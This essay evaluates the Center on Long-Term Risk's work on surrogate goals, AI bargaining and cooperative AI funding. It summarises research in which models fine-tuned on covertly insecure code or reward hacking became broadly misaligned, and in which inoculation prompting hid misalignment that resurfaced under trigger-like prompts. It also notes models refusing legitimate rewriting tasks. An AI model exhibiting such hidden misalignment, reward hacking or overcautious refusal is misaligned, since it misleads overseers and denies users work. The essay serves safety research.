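| Tested | The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues (April 2026); CLR's evaluations of rash commitments (2026) |
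| Written into a developer's policy | No case in CLR's summer 2026 update |
| Built into a deployed model | No case in CLR's summer 2026 update |
| Effective in a real conflict | No case in CLR's summer 2026 update |

Most of these events are the work of people who already favoured the idea. Baumann's essay and the theory let developers learn about surrogate goals, but do not show that any developer has. The workshop included people from outside CLR, though CLR did not report whether any of them worked for an AI company. For the April experiment, OpenAI contributed credits for using its models and Anthropic gave free access to its own. Companies support many outside researchers in this way, so neither contribution is evidence of interest in surrogate goals.

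According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR had begun to draft policies to propose to AI companies. It planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026, with advice from its contacts at those companies. CLR's summer 2026 update did not report that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had added anything about safe Pareto improvements to the documents that set out how their models should behave. CLR would have good reason to announce such a success, so the omission is some evidence that there had been none. However, a company could have written a relevant rule in its own words without telling CLR.

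Such a rule might not mention giving a model a surrogate goal. CLR mainly wants companies to avoid lock-out, meaning decisions that would stop later AI systems from using SPIs. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that strictly forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal because nobody would be left to approve it. The developer could add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

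DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk. A developer might disagree, because the AI would have to judge whether the change is really a surrogate goal and whether no human can be reached. The exception would also count as a written policy even if no model had a surrogate goal, so a donor who hears that a company has "adopted SPIs" would need to ask whether it has only written a policy or has a model with a surrogate goal.

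*CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) keeps this approach for the coming year. The aim is for the powerful AI systems that CLR can influence to implement SPIs, and for the agents they bargain with to take part. DiGiovanni expects these AI systems to be better placed than people to implement SPIs, partly because they will be better at making commitments, and worries that early decision-makers will close off the option. If leading AI companies give SPIs little attention, this is more likely to happen, and other agents are more likely to lose their reasons to take part.

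If DiGiovanni is right, a later AI would adopt a surrogate goal by itself, so CLR could succeed even if no developer ever builds one into a model. The number of developers who have done so would then be an unreliable measure of CLR's success.

### Testing models for rash commitments

CLR is also testing how today's models reason about SPIs. It wants to know whether they endorse, even at a user's request, irreversible commitments that would rule SPIs out, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. Other tests would check for reasoning errors, such as misjudging whether a proposal is an SPI or treating a question that experts dispute as settled. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other models, and later to richer simulated environments.

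CLR has posted a brief report on its first tests. A separate guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, covers the workflow, the next steps and which failures are unambiguously bad. The tests are also useful for pitching to AI companies, whose staff may take the problem more seriously if they see their own model make a foolish commitment.

DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. A collection of striking failures would show that a model can fail, but not how often it does. CLR would need to run the same prompts on every model and report successes as well as failures before anyone could tell whether a new model was safer than the last.

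This work is short of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said its very small capacity limited its progress. Only one of the eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on safe Pareto improvements, with a mentor from outside CLR. CLR designed its August course partly to find recruits, and planned to use it to assess candidates for research jobs. The course required five to seven hours a week for four weeks, with an optional paid project afterwards.

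### The April 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether designers can give a language model a surrogate goal. Besides the ordinary and surrogate threats described earlier, each of the 101 scenarios had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers wanted the model to treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike and to ignore the pointless ones.

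They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The researchers explained surrogate goals to the model, told it to adopt one, and gave it examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat.
- **Three-step procedure.** The model detected, rewrote and answered the threat in separate prompts, as described earlier.
- **Three-step procedure with trained rewriting.** This was the same, except that the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, using 71 scenarios and keeping 30 for testing.
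- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to respond to both kinds of threat alike, and tested it on the other 32.

In one version of the fine-tuning, the researchers took GPT-3.5's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to surrogate threats. The model therefore learned from answers that discussed, for example, damaging rumours when the question was about burning money. Surprisingly, this worked well, and better than training on answers from GPT-4, the stronger model.

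To measure success, the researchers compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. With only 20 answers per version, however, two identical tendencies will usually look different by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the expected effect of chance:

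(x̄ − ȳ)² − sₓ²/n − sᵧ²/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two observed rates of giving in, sₓ² and sᵧ² are the sample variances of the individual answers, and n is the number of answers for each kind of threat, in this case 20. If a model gives in to 12 of 20 ordinary threats and 9 of 20 surrogate ones, the squared difference is 0.0225. Subtracting the correction of about 0.0257 leaves about −0.003. The estimate can be negative even though the true squared difference can't, and a negative value means the observed gap is no bigger than chance would typically produce.

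| Measure | Simple prompt | Three-step procedure | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats surrogate threats like ordinary ones | Much worse than the others | Close second | Best |
| Still treats ordinary threats as before | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Does not give in more to pointless threats | Varies by model | Good | Generally good |
| Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without | At most 1–5% | About 9% |
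| Knowledge, mathematics and coding scores | Lower for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Truthfulness scores | Lower for a few models | No decline | No decline |

The researchers favoured the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. If the first prompt detects no surrogate threat, the model answers the question exactly as it otherwise would. Training GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting also worked better than the simple prompt.

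Some models failed because they refused to answer. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, perhaps because it interpreted the task as a request to write a threat, and the researchers could use only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the capability tests with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions. With the same prompt, GPT-4, which was about as capable, did no worse on those tests, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and attitudes.

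The researchers also tested for unwanted changes in character, but refusals weakened the test. They chose 22 traits, such as narcissism and a desire for powerful positions, and sampled 100 statements for each. Only 197 of the 2,200 statements received a valid answer from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and two were about narcissism. The surrogate goals hardly changed the answers, but a developer would want many more statements before concluding that the training had no effect on a model's character.

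The evidence on burning money is stronger because it comes from 1,216 scenarios. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire that "threatens" a house full of cash.

An average can also hide a serious failure. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. But a model could reach the same average by matching perfectly in 100 scenarios and missing by 32 points in one other. This matters because the scenarios may not be equally important. Most of the expected suffering may come from a few extreme conflicts, so a developer would need to know whether the miss was likely to be in one of those.

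### From those models to later ones

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. With a stronger model, the three-step procedure will probably make fewer mistakes in detecting threats to burn money and rewriting them as threats to run adverts, because both tasks mostly require reading comprehension. Refusals are harder to predict, because they depend on how each company trains its models. A developer would have to repeat the tests on each new model.

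The three-step procedure depends on hiding the original threat from the model when it decides. This was easy with a short text and a single question. An agent that works for days, keeps notes and reads its own messages would probably come across the original threat again. It could then work out that nobody would suffer if it refused, which is the reasoning the procedure is meant to prevent. Training the surrogate goal into the model avoids this problem but had larger side effects in the experiment.

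Real conflicts also allow more than two responses. Bob's agent might answer a threat of hostile adverts by preparing adverts of its own, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that there is no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. They raise a similar problem about third parties, because a real attack might draw them into the conflict but burning money would not affect them. In such cases designers may not know what "the same response" would be, and until they define it, even a more capable model can't match it.

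Making a surrogate goal credible to an opponent is also difficult. The opponent could inspect the instructions for a three-step procedure more easily than the billions of numbers inside a fine-tuned model, but would still need to know that Bob's agent was using them. Researchers could start with an experiment in which a model plays Alice and chooses between the two threats after seeing varying amounts of evidence about Bob's agent. If Alice kept threatening adverts despite good evidence, the surrogate goal would have failed, even if Bob's agent followed it faithfully.

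A commenter on CLR's agenda asked how tests on current AI systems could be relevant to bargaining by much more powerful ones. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study present systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and saw no reason why this approach should work especially badly for bargaining. That is reasonable, but DiGiovanni also says in the agenda that it is unclear how well the evidence will transfer.

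### Would AI systems use SPIs anyway?

Even a surrogate goal that works may prevent little suffering if later AI systems would have adopted one without help. One might expect an AI capable of causing an astronomical catastrophe to notice a change that makes both sides better off. DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely, because AI systems or the people overseeing them might make hasty commitments first. Other systems might adopt SPIs only after a conflict had begun.

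Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems would use an SPI in 90 of 100 dangerous conflicts without a campaign and in 95 with one. If every developer adopted CLR's proposals, the campaign would look like a complete success judged by adoption, but it would have changed what happened in 5 conflicts. It could still be worthwhile, because it would have halved the number of conflicts without an SPI.

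DiGiovanni's case depends on how well future AI systems reason about unfamiliar bargaining problems. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. CLR is building a benchmark to find out which parts of the research it can delegate to AI. CLR's contribution would shrink if models became good at this kind of reasoning before they became powerful enough to make dangerous commitments, but it could be large if they became very good at negotiation while still reasoning poorly about SPIs.

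Another commenter suggested that sufficiently intelligent agents would need no SPIs, because they could follow a policy under which nobody gains by making unfair demands. DiGiovanni answered that this works only if others know about the policy before they commit. Otherwise, a threatener who expected an opponent more likely to give in may already have made an irreversible threat. This answer seems right, but how often it matters depends on how quickly AI systems can inspect one another, which nobody can yet measure.

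DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, a developer that follows CLR's advice to keep options open could still lose the option of using surrogate goals by waiting too long.

### Counterparts who refuse

An SPI also needs some cooperation from the other side. Alice has to choose to burn money, and in renegotiation both agents have to accept the same fallback. If Alice ignores the surrogate goal and Bob's agent responds to adverts as it always did, Bob is no better or worse off than before.

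Higher demands are one of the three reasons for opting out in the Center on Long-Term Risk analysis mentioned earlier. An agent may also opt out because it wants to look aggressive or because it prefers a different SPI, in which case the two sides have to bargain over which SPI to use.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's 2025 theorem gives conditions under which none of these reasons holds. Under those conditions, agents prefer an SPI that leaves none of them worse off than if they had given in completely to the others' demands. But the proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, that each can verify how the others' programs would have responded to different programs, and that agents do not expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part.

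DiGiovanni defends the assumption that A need not expect B to bargain harder because A uses SPIs. Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B does not bargain harder against SPI users. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A has no reason to expect B to do so. One objection is that B might consider only whether A uses SPIs, because agents that respond to finer details could be easier to exploit. B might then opt out and bargain harder against all SPI users. CLR has no settled reply and plans to study how much of the result still holds.

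Lukas Finnveden, who gave CLR one of its more favorable testimonials, also found a flaw in one of the paper's algorithms. The algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional will fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally. It is a good sign about CLR's research that an outside critic found a specific mistake and CLR recorded it publicly. The flaw also suggests caution about asking companies to build in a particular SPI soon.

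Oesterheld has raised a different problem. An SPI may leave everyone better off than the instructions they would have given their agents by default, but Alice might do better still with some third set of instructions. DiGiovanni replies by looking for changes that improve on any program an agent might have chosen, so that the argument doesn't depend on a single default. The 2025 paper attempts this, subject to the assumptions above.

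### Higher demands once conflict is cheaper

AI systems that expect a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to soften any conflict might demand more, just as people with good insurance sometimes take more risks. This could increase suffering if some of their opponents refuse to take part in the SPI.

Suppose that without a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), two AI systems make incompatible demands in 5% of negotiations and always carry out their threats when they do. Once they expect an SPI, they make bolder demands, which are incompatible in 20% of negotiations. If the SPI works in 80% of those cases, harmful conflict falls from 5% to 4% of negotiations. If it works in only 70%, harmful conflict rises to 6%. With these invented numbers, the SPI has to work at least 75% of the time to avoid increasing harmful conflict. If the systems' demands stayed the same, the SPI could not do harm in this way, however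 often it failed.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions for keeping demands the same. *Participation independence* means an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* means the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before deciding, that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the participation condition but fail the foreknowledge condition. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, because it chose that figure while expecting an SPI. If it had known there would be no SPI, it would have demanded 50%. If its counterpart refuses to take part, the extra 10 points can cause a real conflict.

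The order of decisions matters. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal before letting it decide what to demand, the agent has a reason to avoid provoking threats, because it doesn't want Alice to burn money. If Bob sets the demands himself, knowing that Alice will only burn money, he can demand more without risking anything he cares about.

Vojta Kovařík's main objection to surrogate goals is that the standard argument for them has an "unrealistic framing". It compares the same negotiation with and without a surrogate goal, but in reality people may know for years beforehand that they will use one. In Oesterheld's example, someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years trains their AI systems differently in the meantime because they expect surrogate goals to protect them. A comparison of the negotiation alone leaves out the effects of such earlier decisions.

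CLR has considered this objection but not fully answered it. DiGiovanni cites it when discussing foreknowledge independence, and wants to find out whether that condition is necessary and how developers could meet it. The exact argument for the condition is still unclear, and DiGiovanni is not highly confident in the current definitions. If the condition is necessary, a developer would have to control decisions made long before any negotiation, which is much harder than adding a goal to a model.

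### Promotion that undermines SPIs

Promoting surrogate goals is also risky because developers hear about the benefits before they adopt the goals. If the Center on Long-Term Risk tells a company that surrogate goals could make future conflicts less harmful, the company has a reason to worry less about those conflicts now. It might then build more aggressive negotiators, even if it never adopts surrogate goals. Training models to avoid rash commitments could also backfire, because the models might delay the commitments that a safe Pareto improvement requires.

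CLR responds by asking for little from AI companies. DiGiovanni wants to correct narrow mistakes in reasoning rather than change how models bargain in general, and CLR would ask companies to take cheap steps that keep SPIs possible, not to make expensive changes to training. CLR also plans to keep its benchmark private by default, because a company could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning. These precautions limit the damage from a mistaken proposal, but they also limit the benefit, since a company that has only avoided ruling out SPIs has not committed to using them.

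Kovařík also made a more practical criticism. Kovařík had thought about SPIs at length but kept choosing other research for lack of a good way to make progress on them, and suggested that CLR list concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help if most of the agenda were complete. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but was unsure what Kovařík had in mind. CLR plans a library of scenarios in which developers accidentally lock out SPIs. Kovařík's list would instead describe who is bargaining, what they threaten and why the other side would accept a substitute. CLR's staff could use it to check whether a company's new policy would change the result.

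## Influence on cooperative AI and AI safety research

So far, few people other than those who proposed surrogate goals have taken up the idea, but two other parts of CLR's work have had wider influence. Its interest in cooperation between AI systems helped create a foundation and a university laboratory, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up its research on personas.

An organisation influences another research agenda when people outside the organisation study, fund or build something different because of its work, not merely when they agree with it. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety, and the 53 who took part consistently gave high ratings to research on how AI systems interact. CLR had been arguing for such research since 2019, but the experts could have reached the same view by watching companies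 release AI agents.

Shared authorship is also weak evidence of influence. Clifton was one of six organisers of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors and states that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. A donor can conclude that a CLR researcher worked on the paper, but not that any of the other 43 authors changed their research because of CLR.

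### A foundation and a laboratory

In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised and depended on a foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). According to CLR, CERR acted partly on its recommendations when it committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and granted $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). CAIF funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

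Three CLR staff set up CAIF. Lewis Hammond, a CLR summer fellow that year, joined them and became CAIF's research director. Clifton is now a CAIF trustee and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures (formerly CERR, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page).

This is a clear case of influence, since money went somewhere it might not otherwise have gone. But CLR was not the only influence. GovAI, an AI policy research centre founded by Allan Dafoe, credits CAIF's creation to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper he co-wrote. Researchers had also held a first workshop on cooperative AI in 2020, before CAIF existed. The field would probably have grown without CLR, though perhaps more slowly and with less money.

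*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists £657,000 in new grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in 2024, 16 doctoral fellows chosen from 150 applicants, and a contest with 878 submissions. Of those who attended CAIF's summer school, 74% said it had made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI. Tilli acknowledges that the impact report mostly covers activities, because many of the funded projects have not finished. CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for the next group of fellows.

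In June 2026 CAIF launched a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency (Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026)). The fund supports research on test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, the protocols agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, and ways to monitor them.

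### How much of it concerns catastrophic conflict

An s-risk donor needs to know how much of this activity concerns the conflicts that CLR worries about. CAIF's lists describe 17 grants up to July 2025. On a generous reading, four are mainly about severe conflict or its causes:

- $500,000 for FOCAL, on top of CERR's $3 million, partly to understand how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems"
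- 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project at Uppsala University on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others
- 373,000 kronor for a study of what interacting AI agents could mean for international peace and security
- £74,344 for CLR itself, to study how AI systems might acquire goals such as spite

At rough exchange rates, these come to $0.7 million out of $3.7 million, or about a fifth, and FOCAL accounts for most of that. The other 13 include work on combining the preferences of many people, on how humans judge whether an agent is helping or hindering, and on negotiation in humanitarian crises. People who don't care about s-risks could still want this work, though some of it may also be useful against catastrophic conflict, since a good test of whether AI systems cooperate could also reveal when they don't.

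CAIF describes its purpose in the same broad terms. Its strategy named war and climate change as failures of cooperation and did not mention s-risks (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

The field's definitions also no longer refer to suffering. When agents' goals partly diverge, Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome in which one agent could do better without another doing worse. This covers wars, but also an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels all but one. In a case study of shared resources, they use "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and state that they don't mean wellbeing. By that measure, two AI systems would have cooperated well if they achieved their objectives by peacefully dividing a galaxy and filling it with miserable digital minds.

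Still, Hammond and colleagues kept some of CLR's concerns unchanged. They discuss extortion between AI systems and suggest changing training data to make agents less vengeful and less inclined to see every situation as zero-sum.

FOCAL has stayed closer to CLR's original questions. Its head, Vincent Conitzer, told an audience that the laboratory was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" (Conitzer, 2023, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*). Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, propose a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced agents, whose interactions they expect will sometimes be disastrous.

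Nathaniel Sauerberg, who helped extend the theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), has been a CLR fellow and a visitor at FOCAL. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) announces a seminar he gave on SPIs in March 2026, and that summer he mentored a CLR fellow on the same subject. So the CERR money has helped sustain research on SPIs outside CLR, though among a small number of people who mostly know one another. Conitzer and Oesterheld published their first paper on SPIs before FOCAL opened, so the laboratory did not start this research.

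### The emergent misalignment experiment

CLR's influence on research into language models began with an experiment by Jan Betley and seven co-authors. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on requests for programming help in which the assistant always supplied insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

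*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to write bad code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples. Betley and co-authors called this emergent misalignment.

Models trained on a second set of examples, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. The effect seemed to depend on what kind of assistant would give such an answer, since secretly sabotaging users implies malice that helping a teacher does not. "Persona" is a convenient term for what the model picks up.

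CLR's researchers then found other causes. Models could become misaligned after training on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. The same could happen after training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Outside researchers took up the subject quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to follow-up work by OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, and that work has continued into 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This follow-up work counts as influence rather than just agreement because the researchers changed what they studied.

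### Inoculation prompting

If training on a narrow skill can worsen a model's broader behavior, developers need a way to teach the skill without that side effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model during training to misbehave.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally picks up both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. They think the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the training changes the model's general behavior less.

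The researchers then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three kinds of training data that cause emergent misalignment. This almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. For the insecure code, the researchers also tried a placebo instruction with similar wording that did not mention errors in the code. It did not work, so the instruction's meaning matters, not just its presence.

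Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. This is close to the top of the scale of uptake used earlier for surrogate goals, because a leading developer has used the technique to train its models.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the technique can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the researchers trained a model on its own answers or included written reasoning, conditions closer to Anthropic's training.

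Another proposed remedy, mixing in harmless data, had the same flaw. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. Models trained on a mix of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but one of them gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

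A developer who relied on the standard questions would have declared all these models safe. To CLR's credit, Daniel Tan, the lead author on inoculation prompting, also helped write the paper that showed its limits. CLR has since published one paper on what can confound such results and another on an improved version of the technique.

### From malice to reward hacking

CLR studies these effects because it considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of failure. An AI system with the wrong goals may cause suffering as a side effect, but a spiteful, sadistic or punitive one has a reason to seek it. A malicious system would also be more likely to carry out its threats in a negotiation, because it would want to hurt an opponent who refused and would not see doing so as only a drawback. Malice could therefore account for a large share of expected suffering even if few systems ever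 had it.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to be interested. A coding assistant that cheats on its tests is a bad product, and Anthropic has applied inoculation prompting to reward hacking. This could still reduce s-risks. If reward hacking leads to malicious personas, a developer who prevents this for commercial reasons has done what CLR wanted. The effect on s-risks depends on whether the prevented personas are the ones that would cause astronomical suffering.

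The standard tests cannot establish that. They cover lying, bad advice and hostility to humans, and a model could pass them all and still prefer to see a rival suffer. CLR's experiments on zero-sum games and spite, partly funded by CAIF, address this more directly, but CLR had not published the results by the end of 2025. The work on how traits generalise, which any AI company needs to understand, spread more widely than the work closest to s-risk, which had barely circulated outside CLR.

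The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) seems to have noticed this. Its publications in the first half of 2026 were about controlling which traits a model picks up, whatever those traits are. That summer, it announced that it would narrow its focus to malevolent personas. CLR may lose some readers as a result, but that would be a poor reason to think the decision was wrong.

### Splitting the credit

The simplest way to divide credit for a paper is to count its authors.

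| Paper | Authors | Authors from CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment paper (February 2025) | 8 | 1 or 2 |
| Tan and colleagues on inoculation prompting (October 2025) | 7 | 6 |
| Wichers and colleagues on inoculation prompting (October 2025) | 11 | 0 |
| Dubiński and colleagues on conditional misalignment (April 2026) | 5 | 1 |

The first row is uncertain because Tan, one of the paper's eight authors, joined CLR's staff only after that year's summer fellowship, months after the paper appeared. The other author in question is Niels Warncke. Counting authors also treats their contributions as equal, which they seldom are.

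The third row is a bigger problem for CLR's claim. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the same technique under the same name in the same month, in *Inoculation Prompting*. Some of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They trained a small model only on programming solutions that cheated, with instructions to cheat. Under two of the four instructions they tried, the model then solved more problems honestly than it had before the training. They also found the method brittle, since replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

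The two groups were in contact, since Tan and colleagues thank a member of the other group for feedback. But Wichers and colleagues started from a different concern, that developers often train models on flawed scores. They might well have reached the idea without CLR. A third group published a related method for reinforcement learning that October. Anthropic would probably have had the technique at about the same time even if CLR had never worked on it. CLR's experiments added evidence from other settings, which may have made Anthropic more confident in using it.

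CLR wrote most of the inoculation paper but may have changed little, because a rival group published the same finding that month. CLR's share of the emergent misalignment paper was small, but that paper may have mattered more because no rival published the finding in the same month. Others would probably have found the effect eventually, as Anthropic did when it studied reward hacking. CLR therefore deserves credit for a fraction of the months the paper saved, and nobody knows how many that was.

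Claims about counterfactual impact can also add up to more than the total impact. Suppose CAIF could not have been founded without Dafoe's paper, CLR's advice and CERR's money. Without any one of them, the field would have lost $15 million, so each contributor could truthfully claim $15 million of impact, or $45 million in total.

Economists can divide such a sum using the Shapley value. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. Here nothing happens until all three have arrived, so the last to arrive adds the whole sum. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets $5 million.

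Suppose instead that CERR would have committed $12 million without CLR's advice. The advice then made a difference of $3 million, but its Shapley value is only $1 million, because it adds something only when it is counted last. These numbers are invented, but the description "based in part" on CLR's recommendations is consistent with either case.

A donor deciding whether CLR's advice was worth paying for needs to know how much difference it made, given what everyone else was going to do. To add up the achievements of several charities, you need shares that don't overlap. Neither figure measures the benefit to the world, because CERR would presumably have given the money to something else, and if its next-best grant was nearly as good, even perfect advice achieved little.

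CERR funded CLR and, on CLR's advice, CAIF. CAIF then gave CLR a grant to study spite and helped to pay for the inoculation paper. CLR therefore cannot count the creation of CAIF and CAIF's support for its research as separate signs that outsiders value its work. The funding was not improper, and CAIF may well have chosen the best applicant.

### An agreement that changed both sides

Others can also influence an s-risk organisation. The 2019 guidelines described earlier, in which the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) asked writers to take care with pessimistic views of the future, were half of an agreement. Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the large funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the other half, a set of guidelines encouraging the wider community of people concerned with the long-term future to highlight beliefs and priorities that mattered to people working on s-risks.

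EAF hoped that more outside experts would contribute to its research as a result. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave EAF $1 million over two years, a grant that EAF linked to the guidelines. EAF had already moved from public moral advocacy towards research, partly because of feedback from the same community.

One reader complained that the exchange was lopsided. Almost anyone who cares about the future already has a reason to mention astronomical suffering, so Beckstead's side gave up little, while people with suffering-focused views had to present the best arguments against their own position. EAF answered that both documents asked for moral uncertainty and that balanced arguments persuade more people. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the complaint has merit because EAF got more attention for s-risks in exchange for giving less prominence to the ethical views that had led it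 to them.

CLR planned to reassess the agreement at the end of 2020, postponed this to 2021, and then extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff. It admitted that it had spent less time on the question than it wanted. If a charity treats each new mention of s-risks as evidence of its influence, it should also account for the essays that it and its allies decided not to write.

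### The investment in Anthropic

CERR also invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was new, again partly on CLR's recommendation. CLR's review of that year lists the investment beside the grants to CAIF and Carnegie Mellon but doesn't give the amount. CLR, a research charity with about fourteen staff, had helped direct money to a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. Its recommendation probably had a more direct effect than most of its papers.

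People who share CLR's aims can disagree about whether the investment in Anthropic reduced expected suffering. In its favour, Anthropic has studied emergent misalignment and used a technique that limits it. If a less careful company would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place in the industry, the investment may have made malicious AI systems less likely. It could also have earned a profit that pays for more s-risk research.

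The investment in Anthropic may have done harm by adding a competitor to the race, which may have made rivals move faster and adds another system that could end up in a conflict. It may also have made no difference, if other investors would have supplied the same money and Anthropic would have built the same models.

CLR also has some conflict of interest in judging this question. It reports the use of its ideas by companies including Anthropic as a success. CERR has been one of CLR's main funders, and if it kept its stake in Anthropic, it gains when the company does well.

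## Whether the proxies can show the direction of the effect

The dispute over the investment in Anthropic is about the sign of its effect, and the sign is just as uncertain for most of the papers, placements and adoptions that s-risk charities count. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that the proxies are no evidence of progress at all:

1. A rise in a proxy is evidence of less expected suffering only if there is reason to think that more of what it measures helps.
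2. Such a reason requires a justified view of the net direction of the later effects, good and bad together.
3. For s-risk work, nobody can weigh the considerations on each side precisely enough to justify such a view.
4. So the proxies do not track reductions in expected suffering.

Premise 1 mostly restates what it means for a proxy to track an outcome. Premise 2 requires a charity to have grounds for thinking that the bad effects are smaller than the good ones, so pointing to one good effect isn't enough. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

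The conclusion doesn't imply that the work is harmful, so accepting it gives a sceptic no more reason to welcome CLR's closure than its growth.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity persuades a developer to adopt an idea. The chance that this prevents one unit of suffering is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the chance that it causes one unit is between 0.05 and 0.25. Nobody has grounds for favoring any figure within either range over another. The expected net effect lies between 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 units and 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 units, where a positive number means less suffering.

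The charity now has an excellent year and persuades a second developer. If the chances are the same for both, the range for the net effect becomes −0.3 to 0.5. In general, if u developers adopt an idea that helps with probability h and harms with probability d, the net effect is u × (h − d). Evidence of uptake changes only the estimate of u, so it can't show whether the net effect is good or bad.

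The range would shrink if the two probabilities were related. For example, whatever makes the idea more likely to help might also make it more likely to backfire, so that the probability of harm is always 0.05 lower than the probability of help. The net effect would then be 0.05 units for each developer. A charity that understands how the two probabilities are related can therefore tell whether the net effect is positive or negative without knowing either probability.

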